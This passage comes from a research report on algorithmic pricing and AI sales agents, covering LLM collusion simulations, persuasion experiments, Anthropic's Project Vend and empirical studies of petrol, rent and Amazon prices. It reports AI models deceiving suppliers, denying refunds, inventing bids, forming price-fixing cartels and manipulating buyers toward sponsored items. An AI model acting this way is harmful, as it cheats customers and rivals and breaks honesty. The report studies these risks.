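A firm could instruct its agent not to collude. When Keppo and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini this instruction without explaining how to avoid collusion, the price that two patient agents charged fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost and far below the competitive benchmark. By the demand formula, each firm would earn about a tenth of its competitive profit at that price, so few firms would keep the instruction, and the law does not require prices that low.

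Other attempts worked less well. When Garra added a warning that the market was monitored, the average price with Fish's first prompt fell from 1.73 to 1.58, but six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive benchmark. Penalising high prices by reducing the profits the agents saw lowered the average to 1.51. Lee also describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) in which pairs of agents chose quantities instead of prices. A ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did.

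These experiments used different models, markets and wording, so they do not show which difference explains the conflicting results. They do show that a firm cannot assume an instruction will work without testing it on its own system. Asking the model is not a substitute for that test. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 through ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, it answered no.

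### From simulations to real deployments

How far these results apply depends partly on how similar competing firms' systems are. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI pricing tools. Firms that build their own systems will probably differ in their data and goals, and such differences lowered prices in the DeepSeek experiments. But firms that buy from the same supplier may share a model, a prompt and a way of presenting rivals' prices, and how rivals' prices were presented had a large effect in Bichler's tests. Even when Fish and colleagues gave the two sellers different prompts, both charged supracompetitive prices, and the agent with the reminder about undercutting earned more than its rival.

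All five studies rely at least partly on Calvano's demand formula. Prices stayed high despite small random changes in demand and a difference in product quality, but no simulated seller ran out of stock, managed hundreds of products or faced changing costs. The models' training data may also have included descriptions of this market. Fish and colleagues say that published work on collusion, including their own, could push agents towards higher prices. Prices were also high in Bichler's market, where all customers buy from the cheapest seller, which suggests that familiarity with Calvano's market is not the whole explanation.

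Evidence on newer models is thin. Bichler and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Terra three times in their own market, where buyers will pay at most 0.36. In the run without reasoning, two agents charged 0.36 in almost every period. In the two runs with reasoning, the market price averaged 0.34 and 0.29 towards the end. The results so far show no clear trend with capability. GPT-5.2 earned less than GPT-4 in Fish's experiments, but GPT-5-mini charged more than the monopoly price in Keppo's.

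The simulations also leave out managers, who could override the software. In four of the 20 runs with only Gemini agents, every seller kept its price at 3.00 and earned less than half its competitive profit. A manager who compared sales before and after adopting the software would probably notice the drop and lower the price. If the software set the monopoly price, the manager would see profits rise and have no commercial reason to intervene.

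## Experiments with language models that sell and advertise

Firms also use language models to write sales copy and answer customers' questions. The main danger to buyers here is misleading claims, not high prices. In the earlier example of an online shop, a chatbot rewarded for sales exaggerated even when returns made exaggeration unprofitable. Researchers have begun to test whether real models behave this way and how much they can change what people buy.

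### Training a model on what sells

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, each with 8 billion parameters, to write more persuasive sales pitches. The models wrote from Amazon descriptions of 1,024 electronic products, with instructions to encourage customers to buy "while staying true to the provided description". Twenty simulated buyers, all played by GPT-4o mini, compared two pitches for each product, chose one and explained why. One training method taught each model to imitate the pitches that most buyers chose. The other also taught it to predict the buyers' explanations.

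El and Zou then compared each trained model with its untrained version on 1,024 new products and used GPT-4o to flag pitches that were probably unfair or deceptive. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone.

The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods. When Llama learned from choices alone, its share of wins rose from 50% to 56.3%, and misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise came when Llama also learned from comments, and GPT-4o flagged 2.60% of its pitches instead of 2.28%.

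El and Zou used two sets of simulated buyers, one with short biographies and one with only demographic details such as age and income.

| Model | Buyers' profiles | Trained on | Wins against untrained model | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Biographies | Choices | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen | Biographies | Choices and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
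| Llama | Biographies | Choices | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama | Biographies | Choices and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen | Demographics | Choices | 54.0% | 1.17% | 1.27% |
| Qwen | Demographics | Choices and comments | 57.8% | 1.17% | 1.23% |
| Llama | Demographics | Choices | 58.8% | 2.44% | 2.70% |
| Llama | Demographics | Choices and comments | 57.1% | 2.44% | 3.58% |

Misrepresentation rose in all eight cases, despite the instruction to stay true to the description, but most of the increases are small compared with the noise in the measurement. GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times, and in two of the three checks behind the 14.0% figure it flagged the same share before and after training. The clearest increase is in the last row, where every check after training gave a higher figure than any check before training.

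The results do not show that deception caused the extra sales. Llama won about 60 more comparisons per thousand with only a few more flagged pitches, so most of its gain must have come from something else, such as a livelier style or exaggeration too mild for GPT-4o to flag. With the biographical buyers, Qwen became less accurate while gaining almost no sales, which is bad for the firm as well as its customers.

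The training objective omits accuracy, so the theorem on omitted attributes described earlier predicts that accuracy will eventually fall as low as it can. El and Zou's training was too short to test this, since each model went through its data only once. The simulated buyers also never received a product, so they could not return it or warn others. El and Zou suggest that real customers might reduce the problem by penalising invented claims.

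El and Zou checked whether the improvement in persuasion carried over to people. Thirty-eight participants compared pitches for 49 products, written by Llama before and after training on choices and comments, and said which would make them more likely to buy, though they made no actual purchases. They preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in simulation. The significance test overstates the precision of this result because it treats the 925 answers as independent, though each person gave about 24 of them.

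### How far a chatbot can steer human buyers

In a larger experiment, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and let each choose an e-book from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The software randomly marked one in five displayed books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

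The search page and one version of the chatbot simply listed sponsored books first. In the other three versions, the chatbot was instructed to persuade people to choose those books. One of these versions also warned participants about the promotion and labelled the sponsored books, and in another the chatbot was instructed to hide what it was doing. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The last column below gives the average share of their answers that were correct, counting people who noticed nothing as zero.

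| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The chatbot steered people significantly more than the search page only when it was instructed to persuade. All five models were similarly persuasive. With labels, the rate fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, which is within the margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, so labelling could have had a small benefit but not a large one.

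The chatbots favoured sponsored books mainly through selective praise and warnings rather than false claims, so a rule against false statements would miss most of this behaviour. They made false claims about sponsored books only about three percentage points more often than about other books. They added caveats to other books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones, and wrote 67 more words on average about a sponsored book. Conversations in which the chatbot criticised the alternatives were especially likely to end with the user choosing a sponsored book, but Salvi and colleagues did not vary these tactics experimentally, so they cannot say how much each one mattered.

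How much the steering harmed readers is harder to determine. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups, and Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. But the test shows only whether someone valued a book at more than a dollar. A reader steered from a book they valued at $5 to one they valued at $3 would have kept either. The dollar offer also came after the sales talk, so the choice reflected how much people wanted the book after the chatbot had praised it.

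Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored and let people decide again whether to keep their book. The share keeping it fell by about five percentage points in each group that had faced persuasion, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. It fell by 1.2 points among people who had used the search page. Some participants may have been reacting to the news of the manipulation rather than to the book.

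People who used a chatbot rated their experience higher than those who used the search page, but they were no more confident that their book suited them. Contrary to Salvi and colleagues' prediction, talking to a chatbot did not make people more likely to keep a book instead of the dollar. In this experiment, persuasion shifted demand from one book to another without increasing overall demand. The books were free to participants and cheap to buy, so the results may not apply to products such as laptops or loans.

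### A shop that was too generous

A model that runs a whole shop sets prices, buys stock and deals with complaints, so it can help or harm customers in more ways. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. In instructions partly reproduced in *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic told the model to "generate profits" by stocking popular products, and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

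The shop lost money, largely because the model charged too little. Customers persuaded it to give them discount codes and free items, including a tungsten cube. It sold other metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were getting the 25% discount for Anthropic staff, it announced that it would end discount codes, but it brought them back within days.

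Most of these mistakes transferred money from the firm to its customers, so poor direct alignment made buyers better off. Others helped neither side. When one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the model replied only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it also told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. Its second report, also called *Project Vend* (2025), describes a trial with newer models, better tools and a second AI agent acting as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses.

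Anthropic got better results from a simpler change, which was to make the shopkeeper check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Prices rose and customers waited longer, but the quotes became more realistic, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Customers had also grown tired of pressing for deals, which makes it harder to tell how much the new procedures helped.

These customers were mostly Anthropic employees, many of whom tried to trick the model for fun. Tests with the wider public were still small. Andon Labs, the AI safety company that helped run the shop, reported in its *Safety Report August 2025* that its seven vending machines had served more than 500 people and sold just over $14,000 of goods.

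### Shops told to do whatever it takes

Andon Labs also runs a simulation, Vending-Bench, in which newer models have treated customers much less generously. In its second version, a model manages a vending machine for a simulated year while dealing with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund requests. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Models start with $500, and Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000.

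BusinessDay quotes the instruction as "do whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance after one year". The instruction contains nothing about the law or fair treatment of customers. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017, ahead of Gemini 3 with $5,478 and GPT-5.2 with $3,591. According to Claude World, a fan site that quotes the model's logs, Opus 4.6 listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies and said this had saved hundreds of dollars. It also got a 40% price cut by falsely telling a supplier that it bought from no one else. In a version where several models compete at the same location, it organised a price-fixing cartel with its three rivals.

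Behaviour did not improve steadily across later Claude models. In May 2026 Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported no deceptive behaviour and fewer price cartels than before, but lower earnings. In June Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that false claims had returned in negotiations with suppliers. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

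Claude Opus 5 set a record of $11,182 in a vending test in July. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model invented supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

Models did not need to mistreat customers to earn a lot. When Andon Labs put Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in the same market, each received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items. GPT-5.5 paid them all and still made more money than Opus 4.7, which paid none, although GPT-5.5 also joined price cartels. The hundreds of dollars that Opus 4.6 saved on refunds were also a small part of its $8,017. The benchmark shows that some models will cheat customers when told only to make money, but it gives little reason to think that a firm has to cheat to compete.

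Misconduct towards rivals can also help customers. In a test of three competing models, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. After Opus 5 secretly abandoned a deal with Kimi K3, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both undercut Kimi K3 for a week. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Buyers benefit when a seller breaks a price-fixing agreement, as they do when a human cartel breaks up. They probably gain less from another of Opus 5's tactics, offering rivals bulk discounts on stock if they followed its retail prices.

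Project Vend and Vending-Bench differ in too many ways to show why the model in Project Vend gave money away while models in Vending-Bench withheld refunds. The Vending-Bench models were later and more capable, received a harsher instruction and dealt with simulated customers. A model might also behave worse because it recognises a simulation. Five days before Andon Labs published its results, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs replied that nobody has established that models can reliably tell a simulation from a real business.

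### When the buyer has an agent too

Shoppers can now ask an AI agent to compare products or buy on their behalf. Current models have biases of their own, although an agent could in principle read every description and ignore the sales talk. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) cites a benchmark called ACES, in which Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product from the top half of the list 77% of the time. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved similarly. In another study, Magentic Marketplace, agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, so answering quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality.

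Human shoppers also have such biases, but these vary from person to person. If millions of people use the same agent, a tactic that works on it will affect all of them.

Affonso simulated a market where a platform and six sellers could learn to exploit these biases through Q-learning, the trial-and-error method used in many of the pricing simulations. The platform decided how much weight to give quality and sellers' bids for a prominent position when ranking products. It could also give products badges. With prices fixed, sellers chose their bids and how aggressively to fill their descriptions with keywords and other material that attracts AI agents.

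The buyer's agent was a formula, not a real language model. It gave each product a score of

0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bias,

and was more likely to choose products with higher scores. The best product had a quality of 0.90 and a price of 0.49, and the worst had a quality of 0.20 and a price of 0.32. Without the bias term, their scores differ by only 0.05. First place in the list adds 1.30, so position matters far more than the product.

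Affonso measured consumer surplus as the quality of the chosen product minus its price. This surplus averaged 0.303 when the platform ranked by quality and nobody tried to exploit the agent.

| Who learned | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.303 | |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% |

In the model, sellers' manipulative descriptions helped buyers as long as the platform ranked products by quality. The descriptions worked best near the top of the list, where the best products were, so they made the agent more likely to choose those products. When the platform also learned, it gave more weight to bids, which let sellers of poor products buy the top positions. Affonso calls this "vertical tacit collusion" because the platform and sellers harm buyers together without communicating. Competition law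 mainly targets agreements between rivals, so it could easily miss this.

The effect of sellers' tactics on buyers depended on the platform's choice of ranking. In a separate test with fixed rankings, the tactics still helped buyers when bids had two-thirds of the weight, but cut consumer surplus by 69% when bids alone determined the order.

Affonso concludes that correcting position bias would remove nearly 80% of the harm. But the formula suggests that without any of the biases, the agent would choose almost at random, because it gives so little weight to quality and price. The formula puts consumer surplus in that case at about 0.14, lower than when the platform and sellers both exploited the agent. The biases help buyers when the platform puts good products first, so removing them helps only if the agent also becomes better at judging products. When Affonso tested an agent that gave quality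 three times as much weight, the platform and sellers together still did more harm than their separate effects would predict.

The size of these effects depends on how well real agents judge quality, which the simulation assumes instead of measuring. Newer models may also be less sensitive to position than those in ACES. People who check their agent's choices have some protection. When simulated consumers overrode half of the agent's recommendations, the loss fell from 37% to 15%.

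## Market data: what happened to prices where algorithms were adopted

Unlike simulations, records of real prices can show what happened when firms began to use pricing software, but they are hard to interpret. Firms seldom announce that they have adopted the software, and those that use it may differ from their rivals in other ways. Researchers often cannot see costs, so they may not know whether a price rise also raised the markup. Software may also raise markups without collusion, by helping each seller judge demand better.

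### Petrol stations in Germany

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a government office in real time, so that drivers can find the cheapest fuel nearby. The same data let pricing software track every rival's prices and give economists a detailed record of how stations set them. According to the trade press, AI pricing software became widely available to German stations in 2017.

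Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used this record to estimate how the software affected margins, the gap between the retail and the wholesale price. They had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set prices. As Clark and Ershov (2023) explain, the researchers tracked how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it responded to rivals, how strongly it reacted to crude-oil prices, and how strongly it reacted to local weather. For each of these four measures, they found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of the four changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017. This clustering supports the inference that they had adopted the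 software, because other causes, such as a new manager, could change a station's habits in any year.

Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because an ambitious manager might buy software and also raise margins in other ways. The headquarters of a brand, such as Shell or Aral, can also influence adoption by subsidising new technology at its stations. Assad and colleagues could not observe headquarters' decisions, so they used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as an instrumental variable. This method uses only the part of a station's adoption that the brand's share predicts, which should not depend on who runs that station.

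The technique would fail if a brand made another change that raised margins at the same time as it adopted the software. But a brand-wide change would probably raise margins at isolated stations too, and Assad and colleagues found no increase at stations without a local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. If the software had merely predicted demand better, a station should have gained from adopting it whether or not its neighbours did.

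The researchers have reported different sizes for the effect. Clark and Ershov, summarising the version the journal had accepted, put the average rise in margins at about 15%, and at almost 40% in small markets where every station adopted. MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), the announcement of a talk Ershov gave after publication, puts the second figure at 30%. An early working paper by Assad and colleagues gave 28%, which other economists still quote. In every version the increase was large relative to the margin, but fuel margins are thin. In Assad and colleagues' 2021 draft, a 38% rise in two-station markets came to 3.2 cents a litre. Average pump prices there rose by 4 cents a litre, or €2 on a 50-litre tank.

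According to the draft, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the programs. That delay fits the idea that the programs had to learn not to undercut each other. But most stations adopted in mid-2017 and the data ended in December 2018, so the data cover only about six months of higher margins in a typical market.

Once every station in a market had the software, a station was more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to respond to a price rise. The faster response is weak evidence by itself, because response speed was one of the signs used to identify adopters. The difference between cuts and rises is more informative, because the method of identifying adopters did not require it. The programs might have learned to deter price cuts, as Calvano's Q-learners seemed to do, or managers might have given them a price-matching rule,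 as Shell had run a price-matching policy since 2015. The data do not show which happened, or whether neighbouring stations bought the same software, which would make it easier for a supplier to coordinate their prices.

The draft also reported one benefit for drivers, a fall in the highest prices at isolated stations that adopted the software. Average prices at those stations did not change significantly.

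### Apartments in the United States

American landlords have used pricing software for longer. RealPage, a property-software company, sells YieldStar, a program that recommends a rent for each apartment based on the building's vacancies and rent data from many landlords. RealPage bought YieldStar's main competitor, LRO, in 2017. Managers reportedly accept 80–90% of RealPage's recommendations.

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, combined data on annual rents and occupancy in more than 37,000 buildings between 2005 and 2019 with a list of the management companies that used algorithmic pricing software. They compiled the list from conference surveys, press releases and social media. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings used the software.

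They wanted to separate two possible effects of the software. It might help each landlord react faster when demand changes, which they call responsive pricing, or it might coordinate rents by recommending those that maximise its users' combined profit. In a boom, either effect would give users higher rents and more empty apartments than other landlords. In a recession, responsive pricing would lower users' rents and raise their occupancy, while coordination would still push rents up.

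During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings using pricing algorithms charged lower rents than similar buildings in the same city and had fewer vacancies. In the recovery of 2014 to 2016, they charged more and had more vacancies. The recession result is strong evidence of responsive pricing, and tenants benefited from the lower rents. Calder-Wang and Kim count faster price changes as an efficiency gain in booms too, but that gain is in total surplus, and tenants lose if they would otherwise have paid less because their landlord was slow to raise the rent.

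A landlord's decision to buy software might depend on local conditions. As a check, Calder-Wang and Kim predicted each building's adoption from how common the software was in the other cities where its management company worked, and the results were similar.

The researchers compared neighbourhoods to look for coordination. Where more buildings used the same program, its users charged higher rents and had more vacancies. Responsive pricing alone cannot explain this, because rents and occupancy would then rise or fall together as the software spread. But higher costs in those neighbourhoods could explain it, and nobody outside the firms can see what it costs a landlord to let one more apartment.

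Calder-Wang and Kim dealt with the missing costs by modelling demand in ten cities to estimate how many tenants a building would lose if it raised its rent, and where they would go. They used these estimates to calculate the most profitable markup under two theories. In one, each landlord maximises its own profit. In the other, users of the same program maximise their joint profit, so a landlord worries less about losing a tenant to another user's building. Subtracting each markup from the actual rent gives the cost implied by that theory.

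The right theory should imply costs that are unrelated to factors that affect only demand, such as how similar nearby competing buildings are. If the own-profit theory implied unusually high costs wherever many similar buildings used the same program, and nothing else suggested that those buildings were expensive to run, part of the implied cost would probably be markup.

On this test, joint profit maximisation fitted the data better than separate profit maximisation for users of YieldStar and for users of LRO before the 2017 acquisition. There was no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups, which makes a general rise in landlords' market power a less likely explanation. But the test only shows which of two theories fits better, and both depend on the same demand model. Calder-Wang and Kim stress that they did not detect any act of coordination and cannot say whether one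 would be illegal.

### How much did rents rise?

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added an average of $25 a month to the markup on each apartment in 2019. About 4.2 million apartments used the pricing software by 2023. At $25 a month each, the total would be about $1.3 billion a year, slightly less than the $1.5 billion they give.

That paper, dated 18 February 2026, gives the $25 figure. Six days later, in slides for a conference at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Calder-Wang and Kim gave a figure of $53 for the same 4.2 million apartments. They called it "likely a lower bound" because it leaves out the rent increases that other landlords tend to make when users of the software raise theirs. The $25 leaves these out too, so the omission cannot explain the gap. Calder-Wang and Kim do not explain it in the slides. The paper's figure is the better one to use because the paper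 describes its method more fully.

A rough calculation from other numbers in the slides shows that a modest revision to the demand model could double such an estimate. The average rent in the ten cities was $1,431. A typical building that raised its rent by 1% would lose about 3.3% of its tenants, which implies a markup of about $439 for a landlord acting alone. About 79% of the departing tenants would move to housing outside the data. If the rest spread evenly across the other buildings, about a quarter of them, or 5% of all those leaving, would move to a building that also used pricing software. Landlords who maximised joint profit would value each of those tenants at $439, so they would each add about 5% of that, or $23, to their markup. If tenants were twice as likely to move between such buildings, the figure would be $45.

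The largest estimate came from the White House Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), which calculated in 2024 that coordination cost tenants in buildings using RealPage's software $70 a month, or 4% of their rent, and $3.8 billion in total in 2023. CEA used more recent rents than Calder-Wang and Kim but had data only for whole metropolitan areas. It also assumed that landlords were coordinating, citing an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's work, so its estimate is not independent evidence of coordination.

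In *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, Doane, Froeb and colleagues put the best published estimate at about 1.5% of rent, at the lower end of this range. The figure again comes from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper. Doane and colleagues also argue that landlords in apartment markets have little to gain from coordination. Froeb and Tschantz, two of the four authors, have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases, and Doane is affiliated with two consulting firms.

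Their first argument is that landlords gain less from coordinating when their buildings are full. Coordination raises profits by stopping rivals from taking each other's customers, but a full building has no room for a rival's tenants. Average occupancy in American apartments was 94.3% in February 2026, and in Doane and colleagues' computer experiments, the gap between coordinated and independent rents shrinks when buildings are usually that full. This is a good reason to expect a smaller effect than in petrol, where a station can easily serve a rival's customers. It does not mean the effect is zero, because 57 in every thousand apartments were still empty, and landlords who coordinated would choose to leave more empty.

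Doane and colleagues contrast the 1.5% rise in apartment rent with the 28% rise reported for petrol, but the petrol figure measures margins, not prices. If petrol costs €1.40 a litre, the 4-cent increase in the 2021 draft is about 3% of the price, which is much closer to the rise in rent.

Their second argument is that sharing data can make landlords compete harder. A landlord that knows only its own vacancies sets a rent that suits average conditions. If it could also see that a rival had many empty apartments, it would cut its rent to compete for the same tenants, and the rival would respond. The same logic applies in the earlier example of two shops on a street, where knowing each customer's address halved the average price. On this view, the November 2025 settlement between RealPage and the Department of Justice could raise rents, because it restricts the use of recent data.

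Better forecasts could also lower rents. A landlord unsure of next month's demand may keep an apartment empty in the hope of finding a tenant who will pay more, and a reliable forecast gives the landlord less reason to wait.

Both mechanisms would lead to lower rents and fuller buildings where the software is common, but Calder-Wang and Kim compared neighbourhoods and found higher rents and emptier buildings there. Differences in costs might explain that pattern, so it does not refute Doane and colleagues, whose paper offers a model but no rent data of its own.

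Information sharing could also raise rents without collusion, for example by showing landlords when a neighbourhood is short of apartments. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, propose a way to separate this effect from collusion. Nobody outside RealPage knows exactly what information its software gives each landlord, so they consider every possible arrangement of information in which landlords still maximise their own current profit. This gives a range of costs that could explain the observed rents without collusion. If the true costs lie outside that range, better information cannot account for the rents, and landlords must be forgoing some current profit because they fear retaliation later. The draft is preliminary, and its abstract does not report how much of the rise in rents the method attributes to each cause.

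*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) examines electricity markets in which battery owners leave their bids to outside software providers. Bids from the same provider moved together more closely than bids from different providers, and the gap widened after a July 2025 reform gave everyone better information about the state of the market. Closer co-movement does not necessarily mean higher bids, however. After the reform, bids rose when power was scarce and fell when it was plentiful. Rents among users of pricing software followed a similar pattern.

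### Online shops

In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), Brown and MacKay show that some online retailers have software that responds automatically to rivals, while others can change prices only once a day or once a week. Compared with the fastest retailer, the one that updated daily charged 10% more for the same products, and those that updated weekly charged about 30% more.

Brown and MacKay argue that fast pricing software can raise prices for everyone, even without collusion. In the earlier market, a seller's average sales are 2.5 − p + 0.4r, where p is its own price and r is its rival's, and costs are zero. Two equally fast sellers both charge 1.56. Prices rise if one seller sets its price weekly and the other has software that replies within minutes. The fast seller's most profitable reply to the slow seller's price p is 1.25 + 0.2p, so it partly matches any price cut. The slow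 seller therefore gains fewer customers from cutting its price, and its best price rises to 1.63. The fast seller then charges 1.58. Both sellers earn more than before, and customers of both pay more.

A researcher who compared only these two sellers would find that the one with software charges less, even though the software raised both prices. The same problem affects any study that compares adopters with non-adopters in the same market, including the study of neighbouring apartment buildings. The petrol study partly avoids this problem by comparing whole markets. The gaps of 10% and 30% are far larger than the gap in this example, so differences in delivery, reputation or customers probably explain part of them.

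Many sellers on Amazon use rule-based repricers, which usually do not learn. Musolff (2022) found a pattern in their prices called an Edgeworth cycle. Two sellers might undercut each other a few cents at a time from $20 down to $15, until one returns to $20 and the other follows to just below it. Zhao and Berman (2025) summarise the result in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, writing that the repricers coax competitors into raising their prices. Lee describes the pattern as consistent with tacit collusion. Buyers benefit while prices are falling, so the effect on them depends on the share of time that prices are near the top of the cycle.

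Zhao and Berman themselves reached a more favourable conclusion, because they considered advertising as well as prices. Sellers on Amazon bid for sponsored positions in search results and pay for each click. If a seller pays 50 cents a click and one click in ten leads to a sale, advertising adds $5 to the cost of each sale. When shoppers look at only the first few results, those positions are more valuable, so under ordinary competition sellers bid more for them and pass some of the cost on to shoppers.

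In Zhao and Berman's simulations, two Q-learning programs each chose a price and an advertising bid. Sellers gain from jointly raising prices, but also from jointly lowering bids, and ideally they would bid nothing and share the customers. If bids fell from 50 cents to 20, advertising would add only $2 to the cost of each sale, and a lower price would become more profitable. When shoppers compared few products, this effect outweighed the incentive to raise prices, and prices ended below the competitive level. The platform could gain too, because the extra commission from higher sales (typically 15% on Amazon) made up for the lost advertising revenue.

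When shoppers compare more products, sponsored positions matter less and price coordination can have the larger effect. PYMNTS's *AI Pricing Isn’t the Enemy Consumers Think It Is* gives toothpaste and paper towels as examples of products that algorithms could make cheaper, and electronics as an example of products they could make more expensive.

Zhao and Berman looked for this pattern in data on about 2 million products that appeared in more than 2,000 Amazon searches. They used changes in a product's sales with its position on the page to estimate how much shoppers compared products. They inferred the use of algorithms from how closely sellers' prices moved together. As the model predicted, prices were lower where algorithms were common and shoppers compared little.

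The result is a difference between product categories, so it does not show that algorithms lowered prices on Amazon overall. Prices can also move together because sellers share a supplier or face the same seasonal demand, so the index may count some sellers who use no algorithm. The price pattern also does not show that lower advertising bids caused it. Still, the study shows that coordination between algorithms does not necessarily hurt buyers when it is aimed at cutting a cost for sellers.

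### Markups across the American economy

Most studies cover one industry because they need detailed price data. *The rise of AI pricing* (Adams, Fang and colleagues, 2026) instead looked for signs of AI pricing in job advertisements from firms across the United States. The researchers counted an advertisement as an AI pricing job if it asked for AI skills and contained the word "pricing". They found 24,461 between 2010 and early 2024, or about 0.9% of all pricing jobs. They then matched the advertisements to the accounts of listed companies.

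Firms that advertised such jobs increased their markups faster between 2010 and 2023 than firms that did not. Their sales, employment and assets also grew faster, and the relationships were stronger among large firms.

Adams and colleagues describe these links as correlations. Firms that hire AI pricing staff tend to be larger, more productive and more committed to research, all of which could raise markups anyway. A successful firm may also hire such staff because it is growing, and job advertisements cannot establish whether the growth or the hiring came first. They also miss firms, such as petrol stations or landlords, that buy pricing software from a supplier and do not advertise for AI pricing staff.

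A causal link would not prove collusion either, because Adams and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of a single firm that has no rivals. In the model, AI helps the firm learn what different customers will pay, which brings its prices closer to the most profitable ones and raises its average markup. A higher markup also does not prove that buyers pay more.

### Cause, costs and the age of the software

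The studies differ most in how well they can isolate the effect of software from everything else that affects prices.

| Market | What supports a causal reading | What is known about costs | Software studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| German petrol | Brands' adoption; markets where all, some or no stations adopted | Wholesale prices | AI pricing from 2017 |
| US apartments | Timing of adoption; management companies' exposure in other cities; a demand model | Inferred from the model | Rent recommendations, 2005–2019 |
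| Online retailers | Little; compares retailers of different speeds | Same products, so probably similar wholesale costs | Automatic responses to rivals |
| Amazon searches | Little; compares product categories | Not observed | Inferred from prices that move together |
| US listed companies | Little; compares firms that hire with firms that do not | Company accounts | In-house AI pricing staff, 2010–2023 |

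The petrol study gives the best evidence that software raised margins by weakening competition, because wholesale prices are known and the effect appears only where every station adopted the software. But nobody knows for certain which stations had it. In the apartment study, Calder-Wang and Kim know which management companies adopted which program, but they have to infer costs from a model. They also assigned each building the manager it had in 2019, so they probably counted some buildings as users too early, which would tend to understate the difference between users and other landlords.

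Neither study covers language models. In simulations, these settled on high prices within 300 periods, whereas the petrol stations' margins took about a year to start rising. RealPage, whose software the apartment study covers, introduced a new program, AI Revenue Management, in 2020, a year after the rent data end, and planned to retire the older YieldStar and LRO by the end of 2024. The $25 estimate therefore reflects how the older programs set rents, while apartments now largely use the new one, under data rules that did not exist when those rents were set.

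## Field experiments and audits: dynamic, personalised and tested prices

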